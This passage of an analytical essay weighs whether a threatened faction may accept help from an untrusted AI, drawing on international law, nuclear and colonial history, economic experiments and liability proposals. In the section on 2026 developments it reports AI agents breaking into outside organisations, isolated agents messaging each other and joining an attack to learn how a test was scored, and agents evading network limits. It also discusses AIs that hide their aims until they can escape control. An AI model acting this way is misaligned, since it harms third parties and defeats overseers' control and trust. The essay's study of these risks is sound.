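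States that break an obligation in a crisis have another possible defence, the *plea of necessity*. Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows the plea only if the state has no other way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the articles, and the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 without making them a treaty.

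A would need the plea of necessity only if enlisting the AI broke an obligation. It might have broken the duty, which the International Court of Justice recognised in 1996, to ensure that activities under a state's control respect the environment of other states. A might then be able to show that it faced a grave and imminent peril, but it would have more difficulty showing that enlisting the AI was the only way to avert that peril, especially if B was offering terms.

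The bar on harming others is a greater obstacle. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes necessity as a defence for breaking an obligation to a "less imperilled State". Taken one at a time, the bystanders fit that description. A expects to lose 0.4 if it refuses the AI's help, while a neutral state of the same size expects to lose 0.05 if A accepts. But the bystanders make up 98 such states, which together expect to lose 4.9. Since Article 25 also protects the international community as a whole, A's plea should fail.

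A's lawyers could argue that a 5 per cent risk does not "seriously impair" anyone's interests unless the catastrophe happens. On that reading, the plea would succeed if the catastrophe did not happen, and nobody would be left to hear the case if it did, so a rule meant to protect the whole international community would never protect it from extinction.

### Consent, compensation and the wrong of a gamble

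People impose small risks on each other all the time. A driver might kill a pedestrian, but the chance on any one trip is tiny, most people benefit from road transport, and insurance can compensate many victims. A's gamble has none of these features.

Nobody outside A has agreed to the risk. Some might, if they feared B enough. A bystander would have reason to accept a 5 per cent risk if B's victory would be more than about 8 per cent as bad for them as dying. But A would have to ask them, because their lives, as Walzer writes of neutral citizens, "are not international resources". A would also have to decide what to do about those who refused, because neutrality would not keep them out of an AI catastrophe as it can keep a country out of a war.

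A might appeal instead to what people would agree to if they did not know which of the world's 100 communities they would belong to. They would have one chance in 100 of being in A and benefiting from the AI's help, and one in 100 of being in B, which would become more likely to lose the war. Otherwise they would face the risk without benefiting. Allowing A to accept would give each of them an expected loss of about 5 per cent of a life, so they would have good reason to forbid it. If they cared only about their expected losses, including what they would lose in the war as members of B, they would allow A to accept only at risks below 0.12 per cent, the same as the social threshold.

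A could not afford to compensate outsiders in advance. At the American valuation of $10 million per life, each outsider would be due $500,000 for a 5 per cent risk of death. There are 99 outsiders for every member of A, so each member would owe $49.5 million. Even if the right valuation were a hundred times lower, each member would owe almost $500,000. A could promise to pay only if the AI did harm, as the German chancellor promised the Belgians, but after a catastrophe nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

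On one view, A wrongs each outsider at the moment it accepts, whatever the AI does later. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's twenty chambers, points the gun at a sleeping stranger, pulls the trigger, and hears a click. He seems to have wronged the stranger by risking a life he had no right to risk. If the AI behaves well, A could claim that it has wronged no one because no outsider has lost anything, but few people would accept that defense from the man with the revolver.

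A has a better answer than the man with the revolver, because it is trying to save its own people. If A accepts when the risk is 5 per cent, the expected loss of an average member falls by 0.255, where 1 is the loss of a life, while that of an average bystander rises by 0.05. Some philosophers think we should compare people's claims one person at a time, without adding up small burdens on many people to outweigh a large burden on one. By that standard, the member of A has the stronger claim, and no bystander could object to a risk below about 16 per cent. This is probably the best moral case for A, since it treats members and outsiders as equals and still permits the gamble.

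But the same reasoning would permit the gamble no matter how many outsiders there were. It would also let A save itself by a method certain to kill one outsider in twenty, chosen by lot. Each outsider would again face a 5 per cent risk, and 396 million would die. Hardly anyone would allow that. A natural explanation is that those who lose the lottery die, so no member of A can have a stronger claim than theirs, and they far outnumber the people A could save.

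Living outsiders are as likely to die from the AI as from the lottery. The AI is much worse for future generations, because the lottery would leave more than 7.5 billion outsiders alive to have children, while an AI catastrophe would leave none.

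## How people and states have weighed shared catastrophe against their own defeat

Few people have had to choose between losing to an enemy and risking a disaster for everyone. The nearest historical cases are two decisions about nuclear weapons and an alliance in sixteenth-century Mexico. The Mexican case is the only one in which a threatened state enlisted a powerful helper it distrusted. Experimenters have also tested parts of this choice with small sums of money, and AI developers now face a version of it.

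### Whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air

In 1942, physicists at Berkeley were working out how to build an atomic bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough that he went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who was also in the group, said in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he did the calculation while Oppenheimer was away and found such a fire incredibly unlikely.

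Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than taking any chance of ending mankind. Anyone who meant this literally would refuse an untrusted AI's help if it carried any such risk, however terrible the enemy. But Polborn points out that Compton, like most people, accepted a favourable enough gamble once he had thought about it.

According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the figure was slightly lower. That limit is about 400 times stricter than the running example's social threshold of 0.12 per cent. Concern for one's own side can't explain such a strict limit, because faction A would set its limit that low only if it considered defeat about one 200,000th as bad as losing everyone. If Buck's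 story is true, at least one person in authority gave enormous weight to people outside his own country.

There are good reasons to doubt the story. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probability. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of the remarks she attributed to Compton repeat his memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place. Accounts also differ on the number, with Horgan saying that Buck reported odds of one in three million.

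Polborn calls such a precise bound "pure fantasy". A simulated explosion either ignites the atmosphere or doesn't, so the danger is that the physicists have chosen the wrong model. This happened with an early hydrogen bomb, which released two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had treated one form of lithium as almost inert. Polborn suggests that 1 per cent might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Faction A would readily take that risk, but someone who counted everybody's losses would refuse it.

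It is also unclear how confident the physicists were when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that those in charge did not know the test was safe. He quotes the technical report on atmospheric ignition, which found it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". But the report is dated 1946, after the test, and Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time.

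The same fear arose in Berlin. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a "glowing star". Polborn considers this one reason Germany did not pursue the bomb. Nautilus instead attributes the decision to German scientists' doubts that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

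The American case best fits Matthew Barnett's view that ignorance is the main danger and that people who want to live have good reason to reduce it. The physicists investigated the risk and concluded that it was negligible. They never had to choose between giving up the bomb and risking the world, so nobody knows whether Compton would have kept to his principle if they had put the risk at 1 per cent.

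An untrusted AI is much harder to check. Bethe could work out the behaviour of nitrogen nuclei from well-understood physics, and nuclei behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. An AI may not, and no comparable theory predicts its aims. PC Gamer reported that the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students, citing Compton's limit as the precedent, have nevertheless asked developers to calculate the chance that an advanced system will escape human control. Polborn's complaint about false precision would apply even more strongly to that figure than to Compton's.

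### Castro's letter and Khrushchev's reply

On the night of 26 October 1962, Fidel Castro believed that the United States would attack Cuba within three days. The Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles on the island, and Castro wrote to its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about how to respond. He thought an air raid was more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike it first with nuclear weapons. An invasion would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", according to the text the Kennedy Library published as *Fidel Castro's Letter*.

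The Soviet ambassador had trouble working out what Castro meant. In *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, Alekseev (1962) described how Castro stayed with him until seven in the morning, dictating the letter again and again. Alekseev finally asked whether he wanted the Soviet Union to launch a first nuclear strike. Castro said he did not want to put it so directly, but he thought that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union should wipe them off the face of the earth without waiting for them to use nuclear weapons first. He put the chance that no attack would come at only 5 per cent.

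Khrushchev and Kennedy settled the crisis two days later, and on 30 October Khrushchev told Castro that his proposal was wrong. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he wrote in his reply, which appears with the other letters in Khrushchev and Castro's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2015). He warned that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war, with enormous losses for the United States but also for the Soviet Union and its allies, and that Cuba would have burned first.

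Castro replied to Khrushchev on 31 October 1962 that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, but had not asked him to yield or withdraw the missiles because of it. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he said that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing. Both remarks appear in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, a blog post based on a book about the conference.

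Either enmity or his forecast could explain Castro's position. He may have found defeat at least as bad as destruction, which is an enmity of 1 or more. But he also believed that an American invasion would lead to nuclear war whatever the Soviet Union did. If he was right, an invasion would have led to Cuba's destruction with or without a first strike, and Castro argued that it was foolish to let the aggressor choose when to use nuclear weapons. Someone who hated the Americans no more than Khrushchev did could have reached the same conclusion from the same forecast.

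Castro's refusal to yield is better evidence of enmity. Withdrawing the missiles could avert the war, as events showed, but he did not want them withdrawn even though he thought the alternative was annihilation. The Cuban public might not have held him back. When Khrushchev wrote that some Cubans would have preferred a settlement that left the missiles in place, Castro told Alekseev that the entire people wanted that.

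Khrushchev's reply supports the case for self-interested restraint. He argued mainly from what the war would do to his own country and its allies, and named no neutral country among the victims. He also had much less to lose by compromising. Withdrawing the missiles was humiliating, but it brought an American promise not to invade Cuba and left the Soviet Union intact.

The two leaders therefore behaved much as the models of races and wars would predict, with the side facing occupation readier to gamble than the side that had less to lose by backing down. Castro thought anyone in his position would have done the same. In 1992 he said he would have approved the use of short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion, and that John and Robert Kennedy would have too, though the Los Angeles Times (1992) noted that only the Soviet commander had authority to fire them. Comstock recounts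 in *Castro's Big Nuclear Secret* that Robert McNamara, John Kennedy's defence secretary, was appalled by the comparison and hoped to God that he and Kennedy would not have done it. But McNamara never faced that choice, because no one had been about to occupy the United States.

In 1962, Castro needed the consent of an ally whose own people would die in the war he was proposing, and that safeguard worked. Enlisting an untrusted AI would remove it. The AI might lose nothing if humanity died, so Faction A would have to supply all the restraint itself.

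### Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés

In 1519 Tlaxcala was an independent state surrounded by the Mexica (Aztec) empire. The Mexica had never conquered it, but they fought it almost continuously and cut off its trade. Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* describes a people who had no cotton for clothes and no salt, although there were salt lakes nearby. That year Hernán Cortés arrived from the coast with a few hundred Spaniards.

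The Tlaxcalans did not trust Hernán Cortés, and they fought the Spaniards for two weeks before their lords decided that an alliance would serve them better (Smith 2019). According to the conquistador Bernal Díaz del Castillo, the war leader Xicotencatl the Younger remained suspicious and kept interfering with Spanish plans. Cortés eventually had him executed. Tlaxcala supplied much of the army that took the Mexica capital, Tenochtitlan, on 13 August 1521. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls it a "blatant falsehood" that Cortés and 500 Spaniards overthrew the empire by themselves.

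Tlaxcala gained a good deal from its gamble, beginning with the removal of its old enemy. The Spaniards had promised their new allies noble titles, according to *Contact with the Spanish*, from Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History. Tlaxcalans also obtained the right to carry guns and ride horses, which other indigenous peoples lacked. But they often had to press the Spaniards to keep their word. They appealed to the colonial authorities and the Crown to have their rights recognised, according to Mexico News Daily. One petition, described in the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, asked for exemption from tribute in return for their military help.

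Other peoples suffered much more. Tlaxcalan soldiers later accompanied the Spaniards on campaigns elsewhere in Mesoamerica, so the alliance harmed communities that had taken no part in Tlaxcala's war with the Mexica. Spain ruled the region for three centuries. Smallpox arrived in 1520, and it and later epidemics killed most of central Mexico's population within about a hundred years, including a great many Tlaxcalans.

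The alliance did not cause all of this. Europeans would almost certainly have brought the diseases anyway, and Cortés had other indigenous allies before he reached Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalan lords could not have foreseen the epidemics, so the deaths from disease reflect ignorance more than indifference. In the later campaigns, however, Tlaxcala knowingly helped a foreign power conquer other peoples and sought rewards for doing so. This strongly supports the view that a threatened group will let outsiders suffer for its own rescue.

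Tlaxcala's alliance with the Spanish is weaker support for the view that only a group facing extermination takes such gambles. Tlaxcala had suffered hardship and isolation through decades of war, but it had not been conquered. It could find the alliance attractive without equating defeat with annihilation, because it could hope to live well under Spanish domination. Faction A could reason the same way if it expected an AI to dominate its people but otherwise treat them well.

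Tlaxcala also kept some power over the Spaniards, who were few and needed its soldiers and porters during and after the war. It could also complain to the king of Spain. An AI that could run factories and weapons without human labour would have less reason to keep its promises, and no higher authority could make it. So although the Spaniards partly kept their bargain with Tlaxcala, which distrusted them, their example should not reassure a faction much about enlisting an AI.

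### What people do with shared losses in experiments

Experiments can separate some of the motives that are mixed together in historical cases. Milinski, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

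Thirty groups took part, ten at each level of risk. Half of the groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, and the others narrowly missed it. Only one group succeeded at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

This pattern largely matches self-interest. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a group therefore does better not to pay to prevent the loss, and the groups largely behaved that way. At 90 per cent, every player has a strong interest in success, yet half of the groups still failed because some members left the paying to others.

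These results only partly support relying on a faction's fear for itself. The students responded to the size of the danger, but at a 10 per cent risk no group paid for its own protection. The game had no rival to defeat and no bystanders to harm, so it can't show how the students would have weighed either.

*Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel, Hauert and colleagues, 2013) kept the same group size, target and number of rounds but changed who benefited from success. A group that reached the target secured a further €45 per member, while a group that failed had a 90 per cent chance of losing that money. Some groups would receive the money the next day and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations.

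| When the benefit would come | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Next day, in cash | 7 of 10 |
| Seven weeks later, in cash | 4 of 11 |
| Over decades, through planted trees | 0 of 11 |

The last row supports the worry that people not yet born count for little in a group's decisions. But trees are a poor stand-in for lives, since a student might care about future people and still doubt that €45 worth of oaks would do them much good. Most groups also failed with the seven-week delay, which is harder to explain away because that money went to the players themselves. Even a catastrophe that would kill a leader's own people a few years later might not restrain a leader who discounts the future that steeply.

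People seem more generous when the next generation consists of other participants. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2014) recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five, each representing one generation. Each group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the five took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, all later groups got nothing.

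When each member decided alone, the groups almost always destroyed the pool. The damage came mainly from a minority who took far more than their share, while most people did not behave selfishly. One such person can be enough. If four members take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is destroyed. This resembles Polborn's model, in which the most reckless contender determines everyone's risk.

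In another version, each of the five members proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. With the same five proposals, the median is 10, the total is 50, and the pool survives. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured people who would hold back only if others did. It failed when the vote bound only some members, because the rest could still take as much as they liked.

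These results weaken the assumption that factions give outsiders no weight. Most participants gave up money for strangers who could never repay them. Even slight concern for outsiders would greatly lower the risk that faction A accepts. But the participants were not losing a contest to the people they were helping, and giving up 10 units is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting defeat in war.

*"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) examined how people treat a rival group. Two groups of three played against each other, and each player received tokens worth 2 units apiece if kept. Giving a token to one pool paid 1 unit to every member of the player's own group, including the giver. Giving it to a second pool did the same and also took 1 unit from every member of the other group. Players could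 therefore help their own group at the same cost whether or not they harmed the rival.

Players who gave anything gave almost all of it to the harmless pool. Letting group members talk before they played increased what they gave to each other but did not make them more aggressive. In a separate version of the game that offered only the harmful pool, players contributed to it. They apparently did not want to hurt the other side but were willing to when they had no other way to help their own.

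That is close to faction A's position. A does not want to kill bystanders, and it would choose a safe helper over a dangerous one if it had both options. The experiment suggests that a harmless alternative could change A's decision even if its feelings about outsiders stayed the same. But the harm in the game was certain, amounted to only a few coins, and fell on opponents who could do the same in return, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people would treat a small chance of killing bystanders.

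None of these four experiments let a group improve its chances in a contest by taking a gamble that could ruin bystanders as well as itself. An easily designed test would have two teams compete for a prize and offer the losing team a risky move that, if it failed, would wipe out both teams' earnings. In half of the sessions, failure would also wipe out the earnings of twenty spectators. The drop in how often losing teams gambled in those sessions would show how much weight they gave the spectators, and no drop would mean they were ignoring them.

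### AI developers who expect a high risk and continue

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected estimates quoted in the argument that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has put it as high as 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, at 25 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, has estimated the risk at 10 to 20 per cent.

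All these figures fall below A's private threshold of 33 per cent, and they are roughly 80 to 200 times the social threshold. But a developer who stops does not face conquest, so the figures do not show that developers carry on because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose an executive finds losing the commercial race one-hundredth as bad as dying in a catastrophe, and going ahead cuts the chance of losing from 80 to 20 per cent, as in the running example. Even if the executive cared about nobody else, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.6 per cent.

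Such an executive must have another reason to go ahead at a 10 or 25 per cent risk, and it could be the belief that a rival would proceed anyway. Suppose that a rival may deploy an equally dangerous system if the executive holds back, and that only one of the two systems is ever deployed. With the same stakes as before, the executive goes ahead at a 10 per cent risk only if at least 95 per cent sure that the rival would do so. At a 25 per cent risk, the required confidence is over 98 per cent. Even an executive who disregards outsiders needs this belief, because the executive's own life is at stake too.

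Alternatively, the executive may expect AI to bring such enormous benefits that giving it up would be a much greater loss than one-hundredth of a life. Häggström discusses a version of this argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson is judging what is good for everyone, but his limit is far below the risks quoted above. Häggström adds that it would be a mistake to apply such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to die out by the thirty-fifth release.

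Some people may also not mean their numbers literally. Axios notes that inside an AI company, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent. And the estimates describe the danger from AI in general, not the danger that one company adds. Tan thinks several company leaders trust their own systems more than their rivals'. If such leaders believe their work lowers the risk from 25 to 24 per cent, they can think of it as saving an expected 80 million lives.

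If rivals stopped, the two motives should lead to different behavior. Someone who simply disregards outsiders and thinks the personal risk worth taking would continue, while someone who continues only because of rivals would stop too. Rivals have not stopped, but the events of 2026 provide some indirect evidence.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither Hugging Face nor these organisations had agreed to take part in the tests.

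Neither company appears to have foreseen this harm and decided it was worth it. On Barnett's account, these were mistakes that better knowledge would have prevented. But a company can lack that knowledge partly because others bear the cost of its mistakes. A company that expected to pay for every intrusion would have had more reason to check beforehand that its agents were isolated.

The companies then slowed down without waiting for each other. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent evaded network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably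 stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition leaves a developer no choice. They are weaker evidence of concern for outsiders, because a company has its own reasons not to release a product that goes beyond its instructions. The first pauses were also brief. Less than a week after restarting its big training run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk.

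On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, as the news agency ANI reported. Neither company committed to slowing down alone. Leaders who want to stop but fear being overtaken would be expected to act this way, but so would leaders who don't want to stop and are confident that someone else will refuse, since their conditional offer would then never bind them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for one, implied within days that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

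Donald Trump was blunter in late September, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press, although his government had just agreed with China to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. He might believe that China would press on regardless, that the danger is small, or that the gains to Americans matter more than the risk to everyone else. Any of these beliefs would lead him to refuse to slow down.

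Whatever his reason, the refusal affects the developers' calculations, because a company can no longer count on Washington to make its American competitors slow down. The executive who puts the risk at 10 per cent sees commercial defeat as one-hundredth as bad as death. This executive stops if 90 per cent confident that a rival will proceed, but goes ahead if 96 per cent confident, even though their concern for others has not changed.

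## Charging the faction through liability, bonds and third-party threats

Economists usually propose to deal with an external cost by charging it to the person whose decision causes it. A factory owner who must pay for smoke damage will burn less coal, even if they don't care about the neighbours. The legal economist Steven Shavell (2005) describes the ideal case, in which people are rich enough to pay for any harm they might do. They then take up a dangerous activity only if its benefit to them exceeds the harm they expect it to cause.

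Faction A would behave the same way if it had to pay. If it accepts the AI's help, a catastrophe costs other people 99 units. Even without a catastrophe, B's chance of defeat rises from 20 to 80 per cent, which costs B 0.18. The expected harm to others is therefore

99r + 0.24(1 − r) − 0.06 = 0.18 + 98.76r

At a risk of 5 per cent, this comes to 5.1 units, twenty times what A gains. A faction that had to pay it would refuse, accepting only risks below the social threshold of 0.12 per cent.

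However, nobody can collect such a charge after a catastrophe. Collecting it beforehand requires an estimate of r, and A may be the only party with enough access to the AI to make one.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A fixed penalty for enlisting the AI avoids the need for an estimate. Let F be the penalty, measured on the same scale as A's other losses, and suppose that A suffers it whatever the AI does. A accepts only if

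F + 0.1 + 0.9r < 0.4

which gives

r < (0.3 − F) / 0.9

The penalty F must be 0.299 to bring A down to the social threshold. This would be about three fifths as bad for A as defeat, and as bad as 24 million deaths. If A expects to escape punishment half the time, F must double, which makes the penalty worse for A than defeat.

| Penalty | Compared with defeat | A's limit if punishment is certain | A's limit if punishment is 50% likely |
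|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | One fifth | 22% | 28% |
| 0.2 | Two fifths | 11% | 22% |
| 0.299 | Three fifths | 0.12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | Equal | Refuses even safe help | 5.6% |
| 0.598 | Six fifths | Refuses even safe help | 0.12% |

Small errors in setting the penalty can greatly increase the risk A will accept. If A is certain to face a penalty of 0.27, only a tenth too low, its limit is still 3.3 per cent, which is 28 times the social threshold. If outsiders set the penalty at 0.299 but A finds defeat 0.6 times as bad as catastrophe, rather than 0.5, A will accept a risk of almost 7 per cent. Outsiders would do better to set the penalty too high. A would then refuse even perfectly safe help, but such help is worth only a net 0.12 to the two sides together.

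### Defendants who cannot pay

In ordinary law, too, a charge can only take what the defendant has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people or companies *judgment proof* if they cannot pay in full what they owe for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on running it safely, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

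The legal rule affects how much care people take when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose that someone with $30,000 has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and could halve that chance with effort worth $2,000. The effort is worthwhile, since it prevents an expected $5,000 of harm. Under *strict liability*, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The effort would then save this person only $1,500, less than it costs, so they don't make it. Under a *negligence* rule, people who take proper care owe nothing, so the effort saves $3,000 and the person makes it. Shavell finds that negligence generally works better with defendants who cannot pay, although it also fails if they own very little. Likewise, A should owe no penalty at all if it refuses the AI.

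After a catastrophe A has nothing left to take, and after a defeat B controls whatever A had. So suppose that outsiders can punish A only if it wins, which it does 80 per cent of the time if there is no catastrophe. Even if punishment is certain to follow victory, the penalty has to be 0.37, on a scale where the worst possible penalty, the destruction of everyone in A, is 1. If punishment follows fewer than 37 per cent of victories, no penalty is large enough. That threshold rises to 75 per cent if A fears defeat as much as catastrophe (d = 1). Hardly anyone would want to carry out such a severe punishment, and A would know that.

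Shavell suggests criminal punishment for people whose assets are too small to deter them. This punishment would at least fall on A's leaders rather than its population. But a leader who expects execution if B wins, and who considers life in prison half as bad as death, would accept any risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent, even if prison were certain to follow A's victory.

Compulsory insurance, another of Shavell's remedies, adds a company that can pay for harm the insured cannot. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, it can charge careless ones more. Otherwise, full cover may make customers more careless, because they no longer stand to lose even their own assets. Premiums based on expected claims would also leave out the risk of extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim for it.

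### Charging for the accident that could have been worse

Courts can still collect damages after an accident that people survive. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that they use such cases to charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen.

Weil thinks American negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would probably not consider whether it was reasonable to deploy a poorly understood AI at all. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to such deployments, as the law already does to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

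Weil would add *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. He imagines an AI that has trouble finding volunteers for a risky drug trial and tricks people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. The AI has revealed that its aims differ from its makers', and has done fairly little harm in the process. A more patient system might have behaved well until it could escape human control. The developer could not have known which kind it was deploying, so Weil wants it to pay for the risk of the worse outcome too.

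Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to compensate, CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. The last ratio raises the award if precautions against this kind of injury would also do a lot to prevent the larger disaster.

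Weil's example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, which multiplied by that chance gives an N of $80 billion. If CT is $1 billion and the last ratio is 1, a victim with a $1 million injury receives $80 million in punitive damages.

The formula works only if CT is the harm expected in advance. Suppose one such system in ten has an accident, which does $10 billion of harm. CT is then $1 billion, and the developer of the system that has the accident owes $800 billion. Averaged over all ten systems, that is $80 billion each, which equals N. But Weil also says that estimating CT means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. Dividing by the actual $10 billion would cut the developer's bill to $80 billion and the average charge to $8 billion, a tenth of what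 it should be.

Few companies could pay $800 billion, so most would again be judgment-proof. Weil proposes spreading the charge over many accidents. If there are 1,000 survivable accidents for every disaster, punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times as costly as the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, he doubts the damages would deter the most extreme risks. For a company that could pay $1 trillion per accident, there would have to be 80,000 survivable accidents for every extinction for the damages to cover the loss.

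The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models may count as survivable accidents of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. These failures suggest that survivable accidents may be fairly common. But faction A has most reason to fear an AI that hides its aims until it can win. Such an AI would cause no survivable accidents, so its developer would owe nothing. A war might also end before any court heard a case.

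Even for companies, people disagree about what role such lawsuits should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024) responded to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His case is strongest for a company that expects to still be in business when the lawsuits are filed.

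### Charging people who are not desperate

Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to people who have assets and some control over the person causing the harm. Employers are already liable for their employees in this way.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies a similar idea to competitors. If an AI company could not fully pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading companies would have to cover the rest. Suppose five equally risky companies can pay $200 billion each, and one causes $600 billion of damage. It pays $200 billion, and the other four pay $100 billion each. Friedman hopes this would lead companies to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on audits. Safer companies would owe less, under a formula that might take account of computing power and AI revenue.

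A company might take more risks if it expected others to share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own resources. He also sees an advantage in any remaining temptation to take risks, because it gives competitors more reason to keep watch.

The scheme raises the limit on what victims can recover but doesn't remove it. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, of which the five companies together could pay $1 trillion. He also points out that sharing the damages achieves little if courts rarely find the first company liable.

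A losing faction often depends on allies, banks or suppliers who would survive its defeat, and outsiders could deter them with much smaller penalties than they would need to deter the faction. Suppose that A needs an ally's computers to run the AI, and that the ally would lose only 0.03 on the same scale if A were defeated. The AI's help is then worth about 0.02 to the ally, so a guaranteed penalty of that size would make it refuse, whereas deterring A would take a penalty of about 0.3. Threatening the ally doesn't work if A can run the AI on its own machines.

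The law could also hold the AI's developer liable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, proposes this in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states. The bill would make developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 or more deaths, or over $1 billion in property damage within a year. Each developer who contributed to a model could be liable for the full amount, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

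Under the bill, developers who released a model openly would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes it caused, no matter who used it. No developer could escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own initiative, so if an AI secretly offered itself to a foreign government, its developer would still be liable. The bill would not make the faction liable, because it exempts those who only use a model, though other laws might still apply to them.

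Making developers pay would give them a reason to keep dangerous models away from desperate groups, unless the developers were desperate themselves. But after a large catastrophe, the developers would be unable to pay too.

### A bond that A posts in advance

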